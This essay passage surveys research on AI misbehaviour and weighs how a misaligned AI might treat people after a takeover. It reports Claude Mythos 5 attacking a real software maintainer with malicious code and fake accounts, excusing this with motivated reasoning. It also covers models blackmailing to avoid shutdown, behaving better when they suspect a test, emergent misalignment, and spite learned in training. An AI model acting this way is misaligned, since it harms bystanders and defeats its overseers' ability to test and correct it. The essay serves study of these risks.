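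A model trained on cases similar to those in a test can score well on it and still misbehave in other situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave an older Claude model about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations like those in the test. Misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, and to about 1% with a larger set of these examples. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised people on their own ethical dilemmas, worked just as well and also improved behaviour in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on cases like the test, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved more than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

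### Pressure on a real person

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately enabled internet access and that the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

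*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the worst run. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, into approving it. The institute says the attempt caused no real-world harm.

The model had no use for the maintainer's distress, since it would have succeeded just as well if he had approved the code cheerfully. It tried to deceive him rather than frighten him, which fits the earlier argument that deception usually works better than inflicting pain.

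The investigators replayed the episode in simulation, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Even with 16 such additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, yet when they asked it directly, it usually acknowledged that the attack would harm a real person. After they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to its notes, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

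Mythos 5 often justified itself by claiming that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and concluded that the maintainer was an AI. A human using such an assistant would have had the same file. All the clearly invalid arguments that the investigators found supported the conclusion that let the attack continue. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, and think the motive was probably to complete the task.

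They also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios of the same kind.

| Company | Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
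| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

Anthropic's newer models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, while the attack rate rose with each new OpenAI model. But Anthropic's newer models were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. The investigators couldn't tell whether the newer models were better behaved or just better at recognising a test.

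The OpenAI results are also hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might act differently in a real network. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected practical obstacles, rather than because the attack would be wrong, so it might have attacked if doing so had been easier.

### Malice without a purpose

Unlike the blackmail, the malicious behaviour that Jan Betley and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2026 served no evident purpose. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not telling the user. When they then asked the model about unrelated subjects, its answers sometimes included dangerous advice or the claim that AIs should enslave humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because the training examples contained nothing about humans or slavery.

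One explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its training text. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) discusses an account in which secretly writing insecure code is more typical of a malicious character than of a competent assistant. On this account, training on such code shifts the model towards the malicious character, who would also favour enslaving people. Betley and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class, which fits this account.

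Measurements inside the models also support this. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies a pattern of internal activity corresponding to a "toxic persona". Strengthening the pattern increases misalignment, and suppressing it reduces misalignment. Training on a small amount of harmless data can also reverse the misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) found a similar structure in one model before the harmful training. Blocking it during training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but also interfered with learning the narrow behaviour.

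*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) searched a million web documents for the origin of such patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Training models on these stories didn't reliably make them misaligned, but training them on the same content rewritten as questions and answers did. The presence of villains in the training data may therefore matter less than whether training teaches the model to answer as a villain.

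A model that recommends slavery in answer to an idle question has no instrumental reason to, since it gains nothing. Preserved humans could still suffer under an AI like this. If it had taken on the character of a villain, it might torment its captives because that is what villains do. It might do so even if captives make poor workers and a forged film would deter rebels just as well, since it wouldn't be looking for the most efficient means to anything.

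However, making offensive remarks is very different from maintaining a policy of cruelty. Betley and colleagues' model gave misaligned answers to only about a fifth of a selected set of questions. An AI that was malicious only some of the time might have trouble taking over the world, let alone keeping people imprisoned for centuries.

Malice can also be hard to detect. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes work in which a model with emergent misalignment passed general tests after further harmless training, but still misbehaved on prompts resembling its original training. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that a misaligned model can pass its misalignment to another through sequences of numbers, even after researchers remove those with sinister associations, such as 666. An AI that trained its own successors might therefore make them malicious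 without intending to.

### Spite as a goal

Training might also give an AI a lasting desire to thwart others. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) define spite as a preference for frustrating what others want, for its own sake, at least under some conditions. Spite is therefore a final goal, but it could arise because it was once useful, as human vengefulness may have.

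Suppose a company trains several AIs in a game and keeps the one that finishes furthest ahead of the others. An AI can improve its position by scoring more or by making its opponents score less, so training rewards both equally. An AI trained this way might come to value its opponents' losses even when it is no longer being scored. Macé and colleagues suggest not selecting AIs for relative performance, and filtering out human feedback that might reward spite.

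They also argue that spite can make conflict more likely, because a spiteful agent minds less when a fight destroys resources on both sides. In the earlier example of two AIs disputing 100 units, war was worth an average of 30 units to each. Now suppose each AI also loses *s* units of satisfaction for every unit the other ends up with. War is then worth 30 − 30*s*, and a deal that gives an AI *x* units is worth *x* − *s*(100 − *x*). It will accept the deal only if

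*x* ≥ (30 + 70*s*) / (1 + *s*)

If *s* is 0.5, each AI insists on at least 43 units, so the range of possible deals shrinks from 40 units to about 13. If *s* is 1, the only deal both will accept is an equal split. If *s* is 2, each insists on about 57 units, so they will fight.

A spiteful AI wouldn't always need to cause pain. Most captives would badly want to be free, so even keeping them in a comfortable shelter would frustrate them. An AI that wanted to thwart people as much as possible would do worse than that, but one that was spiteful only towards opponents might lose interest once they had surrendered.

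If an AI is made less spiteful, rivals who notice might offer it worse deals. Macé and colleagues still think reducing spite is moderately more likely to help than harm. They show how spite could arise in training but don't show how often it does.

### From present models to a superintelligence

The models in the blackmail study were in a weak position, because Kyle could shut them down and they had few ways to stop him other than blackmail. A superintelligence that had already taken over would not face this threat. The study is therefore better evidence about what an AI might do during a takeover than about how it would treat captives afterwards. The Mythos 5 case is slightly different, since nobody had threatened the model. It was stuck on a task, and the maintainer could help. But captives in a secure shelter would rarely be an obstacle to anything a superintelligence wanted.

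The inference is even harder because models may behave differently when they believe they are being tested. VentureBeat reports that when Anthropic asked Claude to consider whether the scenario was real, Claude blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs where it decided the scenario was real and 6.5% of the runs where it decided the scenario was a test. Salib takes this as a sign that models may behave worse in the real world. However, the Mythos 5 investigation shows that a model's stated beliefs can depend on what it is already inclined to do, so Claude's beliefs about the scenario may not have caused the difference.

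The two cases are also relevant to Matolcsi's plan to protect people by making an AI suspect it is in a simulation. Suspecting a test seems to have restrained Claude, but Mythos 5 used the idea that its targets were simulated as an excuse to attack them. The plan would work only if the AI worried about who was watching it and didn't conclude that the people it was dealing with weren't real.

Present models have learned a good deal about coercion from people. Kutasov and colleagues think the blackmail happened largely because safety training hadn't covered that kind of situation, so Claude fell back on what it had read about AIs, much of it probably science fiction. In a related test, Claude behaved noticeably worse when the AI in the scenario had a different name. A superintelligence might keep some of these habits, but it would be better at noticing when they didn't work, and if it chose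 its means purely by results, it would have no reason to imitate fictional AIs.

The same reading taught models that most people disapprove of cruelty, and companies reinforce this in training. Whether the lesson would last is uncertain. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained a small model to follow a set of rules that included avoiding harm, then rewarded it for answering harmful requests disguised as maths problems. Learning the rules first slowed the shift towards answering such requests, but the model eventually answered them about as often as one that had never learned the rules. In 92% of its harmful answers, its reasoning included an argument that the rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the other model. Some of the earlier training lasted, since the model became hardly any more likely to lie.

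An AI that stored digital copies of people would find such excuses easy to make. Philosophers disagree about whether a copy can suffer, so even an AI that had learned to disapprove of cruelty could adopt whichever theory suited its plans. Excuses for harming living captives would be harder to make, though Mythos 5 made a similar excuse about a real software maintainer.

If a misaligned AI had seized power, its training would have failed in at least one important respect, so the average model's restraint may be a poor guide to its behaviour. The failure might be limited, since an AI could want power and still dislike hurting people. None of these experiments gave a model secure control over people it no longer needed, which would be the most direct test. Researchers could easily simulate this, but recent models might well recognise the simulation as a test.
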